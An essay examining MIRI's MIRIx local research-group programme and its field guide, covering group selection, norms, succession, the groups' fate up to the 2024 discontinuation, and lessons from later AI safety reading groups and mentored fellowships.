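Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued for strictness in *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*, an essay about online communities, some of which he had seen die "because they trusted their moderators too little". He told readers who want to vote down a bad comment, but fear being accused of censorship, that they are right about the comment at least nine times out of ten. Bad behavior does more harm in a living room, where one person who lectures for 45 minutes can ruin a round for three others, who can't skip the lecture as they could a comment. But a mistaken rejection also does more harm than a mistaken vote, because the group loses everything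 the rejected person would have said later.

Choosing familiar people also saves time. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, researcher Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, said it is "just so much easier" to take someone you already know. Freeman added that people from very different backgrounds keep misunderstanding each other when they work together.

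But in the same essay, Freeman explains how this turns into favouritism. In her account, an informal elite is just a group of friends that keeps its power by recruiting people who "fit in", judging them by background, personality and free time rather than by their ability or what they could contribute. "Vibe" is a criterion of this kind, and requiring recommendations further disadvantages anyone who knows nobody in the group, however good they are at logic.

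Choosing people who fit in also makes a group more uniform, though MIRI wanted its readers to ask different questions. When people in the field were interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) about the AI safety movement's mistakes, "being too insular" and "not enough independent thought" were among the most common themes. There was no consensus, and the interviews were not about local groups. Transformer also warns that researchers who live, work and socialise together may mistake groupthink for truth.

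### Complaints about closed doors

Nobody seems to have published a complaint about being turned away from a MIRIx group, but there are several about larger institutions in the same community. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a doctoral student describes applying three times to join the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research that shares accounts with LessWrong. The student never got a reply and could reach the moderators only through a co-author who was already a member. Months after first applying, the student learned that people usually became members by posting on LessWrong until a moderator promoted them.

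A member of the forum's team apologised for the experience but defended the policy. Members can promote other people's posts, which makes them more like curators than authors, so the team invites only people it trusts who have a long record of good work. Nearly all the researchers it had consulted wanted a closed forum because open ones were so poor. Anyone could still post on LessWrong and hope for promotion. The student didn't object to a high bar, but wanted the team to publish examples of a sufficient record, give feedback and avoid looking like "an old boys' club". In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a moderator lists ways in, such as writing good comments, attending certain events, or being "someone whose name I recognize because of the AI alignment work".

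The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences for a movement that overlaps with AI safety, defends deciding on applications without giving individual feedback. It gets thousands of applications and judges qualities that are hard to define, such as what someone would add to the social environment. CEA admits that reasonable people could disagree with its decisions and that it sometimes makes mistakes. One commenter replied that clearer criteria would help good applicants qualify next time, and that rejected people may give up on the movement without the organisers seeing it.

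*My personal story of rejection from EA Global* (2022) gives an example of that drawback. After two rejections, the writer applied again to one of these conferences, was rejected a third time, and asked for feedback but got none. A well-connected friend's recommendation had made no difference, so the case isn't evidence of favouritism. A pseudonymous writer does allege favouritism in *Is EA's AI safety work leaving impact on the table*, arguing that selection by referral keeps giving places to the same people, most of them men. But the writer names none of the organisations involved, so readers have only the writer's account.

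The defences work less well for a MIRIx group. It might turn away only two people a year, so it has time to give them reasons. In a large city, the people it turns away could start their own group, but in Kagoshima Richard Möhn already had trouble finding anyone to talk to. MIRI presumably wants to spare the deciders from giving reasons like "you talk over people", which are unpleasant to give and invite an argument. But the deciders could still explain their decisions to the other members, who would then notice if everyone admitted was a friend of the president.

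### Belts, norms and successors

MIRI's model for keeping members is a martial arts academy. Instructors first ask beginners for something small, such as kicking a target and yelling, and reward them with a belt and some status. A yellow belt then has to watch some white belts for a few minutes and correct their form, and the white belts bow in return. The demands and rewards keep growing until a black belt may become a paid instructor or found a new branch. Students learn that they get more out of the academy by putting more in. MIRI thinks groups that ask little of their members get no loyalty, and that people feel committed to a group if it lets them tell "positive or epic stories about themselves".

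A MIRIx group could ask every newcomer to read a certain paper, or to give a ten-minute talk at their third meeting. Around their fifth meeting, the newcomer might set the agenda and divide people into groups. Adam Shimi found most of the social advice unsurprising for an experienced researcher, but he thought this part was less obvious.

Martial arts are a strange model for people who want independent thinkers. Russell (2010), in *Epistemic viciousness in the martial arts*, argues that the training often makes students gullible, closed-minded and too deferential to their seniors. The essay opens with Russell at eleven, believing a teacher who promised that students could kill a bull with one blow after three years of punching the air. Students who have practised a move for 20 years don't want to hear that it fails, and they can rarely test it in a real fight. Yudkowsky discussed an earlier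 version of the essay in *Epistemic Viciousness*, about ten years before the guide, and thought every one of these risks would carry over to a "rationality dojo", a school for clear thinking.

They also apply to alignment theory. Members can check a proof, but they can't easily check whether the theorem will matter for future AI systems, and someone who earned their standing by working on the group's favourite question has an incentive to believe it will. MIRI's version is milder than a real academy because it rewards members with responsibility and doesn't require anyone to bow. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post recommended that the teacher include some deliberately false statements in every session for students to catch, and a group could do the same. Visitors from other MIRIx groups, whom MIRI calls "ambassadors", might also help, since they have no rank to lose by disagreeing.

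The academy is also MIRI's example of how to balance structure and freedom. Without a visible way of doing things, newcomers flounder and can't tell whether the group would suit them. But experienced members who can't pursue their own interests get frustrated and leave, so members should gradually gain more say over the agenda.

MIRI says that behaviour becomes normal when nobody challenges it, so members should object to behaviour they want to discourage and openly support anyone else who objects. A person who is trying to follow the rules should never be alone in a conflict with someone who isn't. For this to work, people need to know the rules, so MIRI advises groups to decide in advance how to handle things like interruptions and off-topic talk. Otherwise several members could side against a newcomer who didn't know the rule existed. MIRI wants plenty of disagreement, with enough politeness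 and support to keep it from becoming abusive.

Student groups also lose their leaders to graduation. MIRI tells them to make sure that younger students are committed and ready to take over, but doesn't say how. The guide's growing demands on members would train them, if the group meets often enough. A student who first sets the agenda at the fifth meeting will have been in a weekly group for about a month, but in a monthly group for four months, which is half an academic year. Graduation also makes it harder to add people slowly. A group of eight students on four-year degrees loses about two a year and can replace them one at a time, but a group of master's students may lose half its members every summer.

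### A president for people who reject authority

MIRI tells readers to set authority aside when they do research, and then to elect a president with moral authority over the group. The two are compatible if the president decides only practical matters, such as when to meet and when to end a digression, and members judge research claims for themselves. A president may even make it easier to think independently, because without one the most persistent person tends to get their way. The meeting cycle also helps, because anyone can add a question to the list and two members can spend 45 minutes on it even if the president considers it stupid.

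Agendas and membership are harder to treat as practical matters because they shape the group's thinking. Whoever plans six months of meetings largely decides what the group thinks about. Someone who chooses members by instinct may well exclude the person who would have disagreed most usefully, and if they give no reasons, nobody will notice the mistake.

Freeman recommended giving specific people authority over specific tasks, making them answer to those who chose them, and rotating the jobs. MIRI's guide includes an election, separate offices and advice to be clear about each person's domain, but it sets no term of office and provides no way to remove a president. A group could easily add both, and let its members overturn decisions about who joins. Without these rules, members may spend years on their founder's favourite problem even if they feel free to question everything in research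 discussions.

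## What happened to the groups and the programme after 2019

When MIRI announced the guide in March 2019, it wrote that several MIRIx groups had "recently been ramping up their activity", and named three. Daniel Herrmann was starting a group in Irvine, California. Pasha Kamyshev's small group in Seattle was restarting, and Andrew McKnight and Evan Gaensbauer wanted more people for their events in Vancouver. Because these groups got the guide when they needed it, their later history should be the best evidence of whether it helped, but very little of that history is public.

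### Irvine, Seattle and Vancouver

There seems to be no public account of a meeting in Irvine, but Herrmann later worked with one of MIRI's researchers. Two and a half years after the announcement, *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presented a mathematical way of describing what an agent can do and how several agents can make up a larger one.

A Cartesian frame is essentially a table. It has a row for each act available to an agent, a column for each state of the environment, and an outcome in each cell. Formally, it consists of a set of acts A, a set of states E, and a function that assigns an outcome to every pair of an act and a state. In the paper's example, a driver chooses a road without controlling the weather, and the numbers show how much the driver likes each outcome:

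| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose the driver knows only the first two roads and then discovers the third. Garrabrant and colleagues relate the smaller table to the larger one by a pair of functions called a morphism. One function, g, sends each act in the first table to an act in the second. The other, h, sends each state in the second table back to a state in the first. The pair must satisfy

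a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

for every act a in the first table and every state f in the second, where · and ⋆ stand for looking up the outcome in the first and second tables. Here both functions simply match roads and weather by name, and the condition holds because the new road doesn't change what happens on the old ones.

With morphisms, they can define when one agent is part of another. A driver who has promised never to take the country road is a "subagent" of the same driver before the promise. A member of a team can be a subagent too. Suppose one person chooses between "scenic" and "fast", and another decides whether "scenic" means the seaside or the country road. Each has two options and has to treat the other's decision as part of the environment. With three kinds of weather, the environment has 2 × 3 = 6 possible states for each person.

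Garrabrant and colleagues hope this will help philosophers ask, for example, how well a group can act when some members don't share its values, a question they compare to AI alignment. The framework doesn't yet include probabilities, so while the table shows that the country road always beats the highway, it can't be used to decide whether the seaside is worth the risk of rain.

The Irvine MIRIx group can't easily be credited with this work. Garrabrant had already posted the full framework online in 2020, and the paper presents only part of it, for philosophers. MIRI supported the research. The acknowledgements include Demski and Eisenstat, who had started the groups in Los Angeles and Waterloo, and a research group on formal social epistemology at the University of California, Irvine, that discussed the paper. They don't mention MIRIx. Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild were both in the university's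 Department of Logic and Philosophy of Science, so they already had colleagues who could read a draft and argue about it, whereas people like Möhn in Kagoshima needed a MIRIx group for that.

Still, MIRI had hoped in 2014 that the groups would help it find people worth working with, and Herrmann was one. According to his LessWrong profile, he later held a fellowship at PIBBSS, an organisation that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety, and is now an assistant professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. It isn't known when his group stopped meeting, or whether it ever met regularly.

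Even less is known about the other two groups. The Seattle group was "restarting" in March 2019, so it must have stopped or nearly stopped before then. Kamyshev was still its contact on MIRI's final list. Vancouver had two organisers in 2019 but only Gaensbauer on the final list, so McKnight may have left. Neither group seems to have published anything about its meetings or announced that it was closing.

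### Zagreb and four other cities

The two contacts for the Zagreb group, Mislav Juric and Mario Brcic, left more of a record. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) came out in February 2020, less than a year after the guide, and used publication counts to measure the field's growth. All three were at the University of Zagreb's Faculty of Electrical Engineering and Computing, Juric as a student.

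Juric and colleagues wrote search queries for 11 areas, such as value alignment, reward hacking and AI policy, and refined them until about 90% of a sample of the results was on topic. They then ran the queries on three academic databases, covering 1985 to 2019. Research had increased significantly since 2015, mostly because of work on interpretability, which tries to explain how AI systems reach their outputs. AI policy had hardly any papers before 2018. The researchers considered value alignment the most important area in the long term, and doubted that interpretability would help much by then, because a system could give a plausible but false explanation.

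The totals probably include a lot of research that has little to do with dangerous AI. *Expert Systems with Applications* had the most papers of any technical journal, with 249, and common keywords included "fuzzy systems" and "decision trees". The trends may still be roughly right, but the paper is better evidence of academic interest in explaining and testing ordinary machine learning than of the sort of work MIRI was doing.

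Juric and colleagues wanted to show where new research would be most valuable. MIRI's guide tells readers not to begin by working out what the field as a whole needs, so the contacts for one MIRIx group were competently doing something the guide advises against. The project suited people with day jobs and classes, since it needed only database access and patience. It is unclear whether it came out of the group's meetings.

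The paper also cites work by contacts for other groups. Everitt, the contact for Canberra, co-wrote the general survey that the paper was meant to supplement with numbers. Juric and colleagues also cite the paper that Mikulik of the Oxford group co-wrote. They call the "mesa-optimizer", a trained model that is itself an optimizer, an important concept, but add that nobody had yet shown the concept's relevance to current practice. Such citations are normal in a small field and don't prove that the groups were in touch, but they suggest that the organisers in Zagreb were reading relevant work.

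Brcic stayed in the field. He describes himself on his website as an associate professor at Zagreb who studies the formal limits of AI, and he lists a 2023 survey of impossibility results in AI.

MIRI's list gives only the contacts for the remaining four cities: Marko Thiel in Zurich, Erik Engelhardt in Stockholm, Corey Staten and Danielle Lanz in Columbus, and Steve Kommrusch in Fort Collins. Some names are misplaced on the current page, where Lanz appears under Fort Collins, but MIRI's older copy has them in the right order.

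### How readers received the guide

LessWrong readers were enthusiastic about the guide at first, and a moderator featured it. Two readers thought it useful for almost any research group. One complained that its framing made it seem relevant only to alignment, and the other that the introduction didn't fit the rest, which was good general advice. Their criticism was fair, since very little in the chapters on logistics and social dynamics depends on the subject. But MIRI was writing for its own groups, and people starting groups in other fields, such as chemistry, could still have used the guide.

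LessWrong's vote on the best posts of 2019 was a stricter test of the guide. The moderators' *2019 Review* reports that 88 people voted on 116 posts. A post needed two nominations and a review to qualify. The guide probably qualified, since several people reviewed it, but it did not make the top 15 in the ranking by the 61 voters with the highest standing on the site.

Several voters said in the comments on *2019 review voting results* that they had skipped many alignment posts because they didn't feel able to judge them. But another commenter pointed out that AI posts had received about as many votes as the others, so this probably doesn't explain the guide's result. Voters ranked other work by MIRI's researchers highly. Demski or Garrabrant wrote or co-wrote four of the top 15 posts, and *Risks from Learned Optimization* came second. People seem to have liked the guide without considering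 it one of the most important things they had read that year.

None of this shows whether anyone used the guide. Nobody in the discussion seems to describe starting a MIRIx group because of it, or trying its meeting structure and finding that it worked. One reader called it an awesome introduction but stopped after the first section, for reasons given in that section. Adam Shimi, who wrote the most detailed review, had no plans to start a group. Trazzi came closest to using it. He recommended that organisers reread it before and after every meetup, and asked them to describe their own experiences below his comment. The commenter from QRI offered practical tips, but QRI had developed its habits independently of the guide.

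That is weak evidence against the guide, because people who found it useful had little reason to go back and comment. MIRI could have asked the groups a year later what they had tried. If it did, it doesn't seem to have published the answers.

### An hour a week online in 2020

At least one MIRIx organiser also took part in a weekly online alignment group. The LessWrong user Elriggs wrote up one of its meetings in *Mapping Out Alignment* in 2020, but doesn't call the group a MIRIx group. The participants included Alex Mennen, MIRI's contact for Los Angeles, and Shimi. The group met for an hour on Tuesdays, and anyone who wanted to join could message Elriggs.

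That week the group used short timed exercises to answer two questions about how to divide up the field. Shimi sorted approaches by how well people would need to understand an AI system for each to work. He also asked why anyone needed AI systems that pursue goals at all, and was writing a series of posts about this with three others. Mennen thought there was some chance of avoiding such systems but expected them to arrive first, and so thought people had to work out how to align them.

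Mennen also explained why it is hard to give an AI a goal. A goal has to rank outcomes, which requires some way to describe them. Describing them at the most basic level of physics is difficult because nobody knows for certain what that level is, and even a perfect physical description wouldn't identify the things people care about. A description in everyday terms might work better, but the AI would then need a way to keep its goal when it discovered that the things those terms describe were made of something more fundamental.

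A member called Gurkenglas wanted alignment researchers to concentrate on language models. He expected that in a few years a model could imitate a researcher's thoughts, and people could have it write out a thousand years of them. Elriggs replied that this "feels like a jump" and asked whether such a model would build on its ideas or just repeat itself. Gurkenglas suggested a prompt about a man who lives in a room for a million days and forgets everything each night except what he wrote on the blackboard. The man can build on his progress by making small changes to the blackboard every day. Gurkenglas said a person might get stuck in a loop too, so the model might need only a few tips on how to avoid it.

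This is a good conversation by the guide's standards. Gurkenglas made a bold claim, Elriggs said exactly where he stopped following it, and the answer was more specific than the claim. But Elriggs complained that the questions hadn't left enough time to discuss everyone's ideas, and proposed two other formats for the next week. In one, members would spend five minutes listing proposals, up to ten minutes discussing each, and three minutes on what had gone well. With one proposal from each of five people, the meeting would take up to 58 minutes. In the other, each person would take up to two minutes to describe the most important alignment task they could work on and why it mattered, then answer questions for 5 to 15 minutes. An hour would be enough for three to eight people.

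Both changes bring the group closer to MIRI's model of transmitters and receivers. Elriggs doesn't mention the guide, so the group may have made the changes independently, after finding that five people answering the same question under a time limit produce many answers and little discussion. The guide's meeting structure sets aside 45 minutes for a single conversation, which is hard to fit into a one-hour call.

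The group also did without some things that the guide treats as important. It had no room or food to pay for, and Elriggs invited readers to join without mentioning any interview or recommendation. Someone as isolated as Möhn had been could have joined from home, although 7 p.m. GMT is 4 a.m. in Japan. It isn't clear how long the group lasted.

### MIRI's withdrawal

MIRI had started to move away from its outside groups before it published the guide. In November 2018 it announced new research directions whose results it would keep private by default. Juric and colleagues in Zagreb wrote that MIRI had decided not to publish most of its work for security reasons. They suspected that similar decisions elsewhere might partly explain why they had found so few papers on reward hacking and interruptibility. They also complained that much of the field's interesting work appeared only in blog posts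 and comments, which made people more likely to reinvent it.

The secrecy left groups that met to read MIRI's papers with fewer new ones to read. It also made the guide's advice to ask your own questions more necessary, because outsiders could no longer learn many of MIRI's questions. They could still read some new theory, including Garrabrant's posts on Cartesian frames. But if MIRI had privately tried an idea and given up on it, a group in Stockholm could spend a year on the same idea without knowing. One writer later complained similarly about MIRI's unpublished failures, and suggested that more MIRIx chapters might get more people trying different approaches.

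MIRI's advice to newcomers also changed. Longterm Wiki's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence* preserves two notes that MIRI added to the top of its old research guide. In the first, from March 2019, MIRI recommended the field guide but also advised people with a computer science background to apply for its AI risk workshops and engineering jobs, and said they didn't need to know its research beforehand. People who could program could therefore apply to MIRI directly, without going through a local group.

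At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed and that it was looking for other plans. According to the second note, from June 2022, MIRI was still hiring, but less than before, and wasn't running its workshops on AI risk. It still recommended the field guide, along with an article on becoming an independent researcher and some recorded conversations. It referred people with further questions to LessWrong or to Buck Shlegeris at Redwood Research, another alignment organisation. The 2019 note had also listed Shlegeris as a contact, for people unsure whether to apply, but at a MIRI address.

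By then MIRIx had lost most of its original purpose. Two of MIRI's three reasons for funding the groups had been recruitment, but MIRI now had few jobs and no workshops on AI risk to offer any promising organisers it found. The remaining reason was to get more people to think about AI safety, and by 2022 many others were working on that.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. It had come to believe that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI has a team that studies how an international agreement could work. With these priorities, MIRI has no obvious reason to pay for MIRIx meetings on topics such as logical uncertainty.

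MIRI announced at the top of its programme page that MIRIx "has been discontinued as of 2024" and thanked past organisers and participants. It gave no reason or exact date. It left the old text below the notice, including the offer to reimburse expenses.

The page ends with an incomplete list of 15 groups. It omits Irvine, which MIRI had announced, as well as Waterloo. The older copy of the page lists the same groups and contacts. That copy recommends the field guide, so it dates from March 2019 or later, and MIRI doesn't seem to have changed the list between then and the closure. Someone's name on the list in 2024 may therefore mean only that they were a contact in 2019.

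### Why the groups faded

MIRI's change of course explains the end of the programme fairly well, even though MIRI didn't give it as the reason. It doesn't explain why the groups stopped meeting, if they did. Members could meet without MIRI's money by buying their own snacks, and the first workshop in Los Angeles took place before the programme existed. Losing MIRI's attention may have mattered more than losing its money, because members who hoped its researchers would notice them had less reason to come once MIRI was hardly hiring. However, no organiser is on record as having stopped for this reason.

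The COVID-19 pandemic is an obvious possible explanation. The guide recommends meeting in living rooms, sharing meals and working at whiteboards, which became difficult or illegal in many cities in the spring of 2020. A new group would have had about a year to establish itself before then. But no source on any of the groups mentions the pandemic, and it can't explain what happened in Seattle, where the group had already stalled once by March 2019, or in Vancouver, where the group was already short of people. Elriggs's group also shows that a group could continue online, at least for a while.

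There is better evidence that organisers moved on. Herrmann is now at a university across the United States from Irvine, and the founders in Los Angeles and Waterloo joined MIRI. These organisers took up other work, but it isn't known whether their groups ended as a result. The Los Angeles group still had a contact after its founders left, so a group could survive a change of leader, at least nominally. The guide tells student groups to prepare successors. Most of the other groups had only one contact, and there is no record of who, if anyone, was ready to take over.

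Herrmann's fellowship is also the only known link between these eight groups and the mentored programmes that were growing at the time. These programmes offered newcomers experienced supervisors and often a salary, so they very likely attracted some people who would otherwise have joined a local group. But members could also return from a fellowship of a few months with more to teach their group, and nobody seems to have asked former MIRIx members which happened more often.

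The groups may have stopped without any special cause. Groups that depend on one or two people's free time often end because someone has a child, changes jobs or loses interest. If, for illustration, each group had a one in four chance of stopping in any given year, about 24% would be left after five years, or between three and four of the 15 on MIRI's list. To keep the number steady, MIRI would have had to help start three or four new groups every year. It named one new group when it released the guide, and there is no sign that it announced any others later.

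## What groups of 2022 to 2026 show about the advice

Several groups that started after the guide came out have published accounts of what went wrong. None of their organisers were trying to test MIRI's advice, and most wanted to train people or start them on careers in AI safety rather than produce theory. They also had more money and help than a MIRIx group. But they had to make many of the same decisions, such as how many people to invite and how much to read, so their experience is a rough check on the guide.

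### Starting small

MIRI tells founders to try doing research with one or two partners before they invite anyone else. AI Plans, which had run hackathons on testing AI systems, did roughly the opposite with its Moonshot Alignment Program. According to *Directly try solving alignment for 5 weeks* (2025), the program was to be a part-time research sprint from 2 August to 6 September 2025, open to anyone. Participants would form teams of three to five and work at least ten hours a week. Two of its four main tracks were about agent foundations, MIRI's former speciality, and Abram Demski was one of the mentors.

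The program described in *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* started two weeks late, and only about 15 of the 298 people who signed up took part. About half of those who signed up had doctorates. The organiser blames mistakes that were mostly avoidable. One was promising personal feedback to the first 300 applicants. The organiser had planned to delegate this, but it required technical knowledge, good communication skills and several free hours a day, and nobody else on the team had all three. At 15 minutes each, 298 applications would take about 75 hours. A teammate also wrote software to rank the applicants, but it needed several days of repairs and was slower than ranking them by hand. The team also had to write a research guide for each track, and found that it first had to read a great deal and learn a lot of mathematics.

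Two or three people trying out research together would have needed none of this. They wouldn't have had applicants to rank, and under MIRI's method they could have started from their own questions without a research guide. But size alone doesn't explain the failure. One reader pointed out that the organiser could have dropped the feedback, or sent it a month later, and started on time. AI Plans's first hackathon on testing had also been chaotic, but its second went well. Through the publicity, the organiser also met senior researchers, including one who now leads the team's theory research.

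The organiser later recruited Gurkenglas, who had argued for working on language models in Elriggs's online group in 2020. Gurkenglas lives nearby and regularly points out flaws in the organiser's ideas, so the organiser now has something like the small partnership that MIRI recommends starting with.

Lucy and Josh, who founded an AI safety group at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver in 2024, had a better start. They saw no AI safety community in the city, although MIRI still listed a contact for a group there. They built a team of four and held a launch event that drew over 50 people. Three guests offered to help, and two of them later joined the core team.

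The founders' team made up less than a tenth of the people at that event, whereas MIRI recommends at least a quarter. The founders welcomed every concern about AI, from deepfakes to extinction, and people who worried mainly about extinction were always in the minority. Most members wanted to talk more about present-day risks, which was not why Lucy and Josh had started the group. They now advise anyone who wants to focus on catastrophic risks to start small, make that focus part of the group's culture and then expand. MIRI gives nearly the same reason for keeping the first meetings small. Lucy and Josh don't mention the guide and seem to have reached this view by doing the opposite, which makes their experience some of the best evidence for any of MIRI's rules. But they also consider the launch a success, and a group that mainly wants people to take its courses may do well to start with a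 large group.

Even a small group can need a long time to agree on a direction. Aether, an independent group that studies the safety of AI agents built on language models, spent its first two weeks of full-time work mostly on this. *How we spent our first two weeks as an independent AI safety research group* describes the members' discussions of how to do good research and which kinds of work others were neglecting. They thought the main benefit was being "on the same page". Two full-time weeks are about 80 hours, which would take a group that meets for one four-hour afternoon a month more than a year and a half.

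### Reading and research

Students at Harvard and MIT built their groups around reading, which MIRI wanted to limit to less than half of a group's meetings. In the autumn of 2022, about 15 of them met weekly to read alignment papers. Within three months they had expanded these meetings into two large organisations, the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment. Over 230 people applied for their introductory course, and about 130 enrolled in 13 weekly reading groups. About 60 were still attending near the end of the term.

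The organisers had people do the reading during the meeting, over food, instead of at home. This lengthened meetings from 90 minutes to two hours and the course from seven weeks to ten, but people understood the texts better and had much better discussions. A MIRIx group could easily have copied this, and it would have suited members with jobs. The staffing would have been harder to copy, since all but one of the reading group leaders had done research on the subject and more than a dozen organisers each gave over ten hours a week.

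The Harvard group also had an office, which the organisers thought helped a lot. The MIT group met in various classrooms and lost many more of its participants. But it also started later, and fewer people joined with friends, so the organisers couldn't tell how much the office mattered. MIRI asks only for a quiet private room, and a group of six probably doesn't need more.

By the end of the term, the organisers thought they had spent too much effort on beginners. The MIT group had few advanced meetings until late in the term. A scheme that paired 20 students with research mentors started only in late October, and most of the students did little research. MIRI's limit on reading is meant to prevent this sort of drift, but the organisers wanted more advanced reading groups as well as more research. A group of about eight who read papers on the science of deep learning had come up with research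 ideas. The difficulty of the material may matter more than the number of meetings spent on it. Many participants in the introductory course liked the recent technical work best, but it came in weeks seven and eight, after many others had left.

In Vancouver, Lucy and Josh tried twice to get students on their introductory course to do short research projects. The first attempt was optional and fell in a mid-term break, and nobody did a project. Two people came to the second, a small hackathon without mentors in the week before final exams. The founders blamed the timing and thought they should have made a project part of the course from the start. MIRI avoids this problem by having people do research at the first meeting, before they get used to only reading.

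The Vancouver group also held discussions every two weeks on topics that participants suggested, which is the closest any of these groups came to MIRI's practice of listing questions on a whiteboard. Six to nine people usually came. Their views differed so much that it was hard to maintain a shared understanding, and the founders recommend holding social events instead. This is only weak evidence against MIRI's method, because MIRI would have split that many people into smaller groups, each with a single question.

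### With and without a mentor

MIRIx groups worked without supervision, but many newcomers now start in programmes where they do research under an experienced mentor. One of the largest is MATS, which began with a five-person pilot. In its call for summer 2026, MATS reported that it had had 446 fellows and more than 100 mentors over four years. It also said that fellows had co-written over 150 papers, that about 80% of alumni worked in AI safety or security, and that about 10% had co-founded a startup in the field. In 2026 it moved to three cohorts a year, the latest of which ended on 4 December. The AI company Anthropic runs a similar programme, which has had over 200 fellows since early 2025. More than 65% of them have published work from it.

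By comparison, only two papers clearly came out of MIRIx groups, the Los Angeles group's on the Benford test and the one on the off switch. But MIRIx members met in their free time, and anyone could start a group, whereas MATS accepted only 7% of applicants to its latest round, according to a 2024 talk by Ryan Kidd, one of its leaders. People who got in would probably do well without a mentor too. It would help to know how many of the applicants who narrowly missed a place also went on to work in AI safety.

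Lucy and Josh's group was less selective, accepting 32 of 58 applicants in its first term, and its results were more modest. They asked participants at the first and last sessions how strongly they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The answers hardly changed, which surprised Josh, who had expected good arguments to change many students' plans. Twenty-two people answered at the first session and 16 at the last, so even a small rise could have come from less interested people leaving. About seven former participants now work in AI safety, and Josh guesses that the group helped some of them decide. A MIRIx group would be unlikely to do as well, since it usually had far fewer members.

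Kidd's list of what new researchers need includes technical skills, good mentorship, publications and support from a community. A local group can offer community and some practice, but its members can rarely tell one another which ideas have already failed. Richard Möhn in Kagoshima, for example, needed a researcher online to find the flaw in his experiment. A fellow, however, spends much of the programme on a research direction that a mentor chose. MIRI wanted to avoid this when it asked readers to find their own questions.

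Mentored programmes now cover theory too. MATS has a theory track that includes agent foundations, for which it seeks people with "deep mathematical maturity". PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* announced six weeks of full-time, mentored work on mathematical approaches to alignment, which PIBBSS organised with another group, Iliad. The two groups hoped that participants would then raise money to continue, in some cases by starting new research groups. MIRI had instead hoped that people would start in a local group and then come to work with its researchers. Working with a mentor first seems better for theory, because people who then start a group can pass on what they have learned.

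No group in 2025 or 2026 seems to have published an account of working on alignment theory without mentors. The Moonshot programme expected its teams to organise themselves, but it also offered mentors. So it seems that nobody has recently tried the kind of unmentored group that MIRI paid for, and the success of mentored programmes doesn't show that such a group would fail.

### Who joins and who comes back

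MIRI tells groups to trust their instincts about who fits. In *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team*, Draganov and Robertson (2026) describe a more careful way to choose people. They were hiring for a funded team of eight in London that works with the British government's AI Security Institute. They paid 50 applicants about $200 each to spend four hours writing a research proposal, and graded the proposals without knowing who had written them. Draganov thought this test and the references would have been enough to judge research ability. The interviews mainly helped show who would fit in.

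Instinct may therefore be a reasonable guide to whether someone will be pleasant to work with, but a poor guide to how well they think. A local group can't spend $10,000 on a test, but it could ask each applicant for a page about something that puzzles them, then read the pages with the names removed. This would give a good thinker with no friends in the group a fairer chance. Draganov and Robertson also hired seven researchers at once, against MIRI's advice to add people slowly, but the team was too new for them to say whether its culture was good.

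The Vancouver group's experience supports MIRI's advice about food. Fifteen people joined its technical training course, which met for four hours on Thursday evenings for seven weeks. Other groups had warned the organisers to expect a sharp drop in attendance, but few people left. The course's leader attributed this mostly to luck, but thought the free dinners, which cost 10 to 13 Canadian dollars a head, were probably the most important thing the group had done. MIRI argued that good food helps people think. The Vancouver course suggests only that food keeps people coming back, though that may matter more to a small group.

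Asking for commitment seems to help too. Anyone could drop in on the Vancouver group's weekly reading group on AI policy, and about five people usually did. Like MIRI, Lucy and Josh recommend asking for more commitment than that. The training course asked people to come every week, but its leader let them arrive late or leave early.

### Interest and succession

After running Oxford's AI safety group for a year, a student listed mistakes that included keeping the previous year's plan without much thought, on the assumption that smarter people had already worked out what to do. The organiser now thinks a completely different approach might have worked better, and that even a similar plan would have been more motivating if it had felt like their own. MIRI makes the same argument against deferring to authority in research.

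The organiser had also planned backwards from an ideal result and paid too little attention to what the team was good at and wanted to do. Talks, logistics and introductory social events were stressful, while reading groups, informal discussions and research sprints were fun. The group tried to serve everyone from philosophers to engineers, and did many things passably. Its greatest successes came from people who each took charge of one thing they loved.

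Despite the interest, nobody was keen to put up posters, book rooms or answer the university's emails. The Oxford organiser, who disliked giving fellow students boring jobs, did much of this work alone. MIRI recommends electing someone to look after food and rooms, which would have helped. The organiser suggested tracking the recurring tasks and sharing them out fairly.

The same conflict made it hard to find a successor. The group had looked for technical students interested in research, who found it more exciting than organising and thought it carried more status. The organiser had taken the job mainly because nobody else seemed willing to. MIRI's martial arts model assumes that people see responsibility for the group as a reward, but the best members of a research group may see it as a distraction. The problem would be worse in a MIRIx group, where everyone is there for the theory. The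 Oxford organiser found a successor and thought the handover went very well, but put this down to luck.

Lucy and Josh were in their last year when they started the Vancouver group, so they knew they would need successors. Only one participant from the first term wanted to lead a reading group in the second, fewer than they had hoped. By the end of the year, their leadership team had grown to 12, and they handed the group over. They advise founders to speak privately with the most engaged members early, and to have each team member write down how their job works before the year ends.

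Lucy also spent the second term at a research fellowship in London. The group carried on because each of its programmes had its own leader, and most needed little oversight. A group can therefore survive losing an organiser to a fellowship, but most of the MIRIx groups on MIRI's list had only one contact.

### Discussing ideas in pairs

In MIRI's model, two people do most of the talking. The results in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) have some bearing on conversation, although the study was not designed to examine it. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals that an AI model had written. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair. Guessing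 would give about 50%.

| How confident the researcher was | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly | 56% | 46% |
| Moderately | 49% | 42% |
| Strongly | 59% | 68% |
| All researchers | 53% | 49% |

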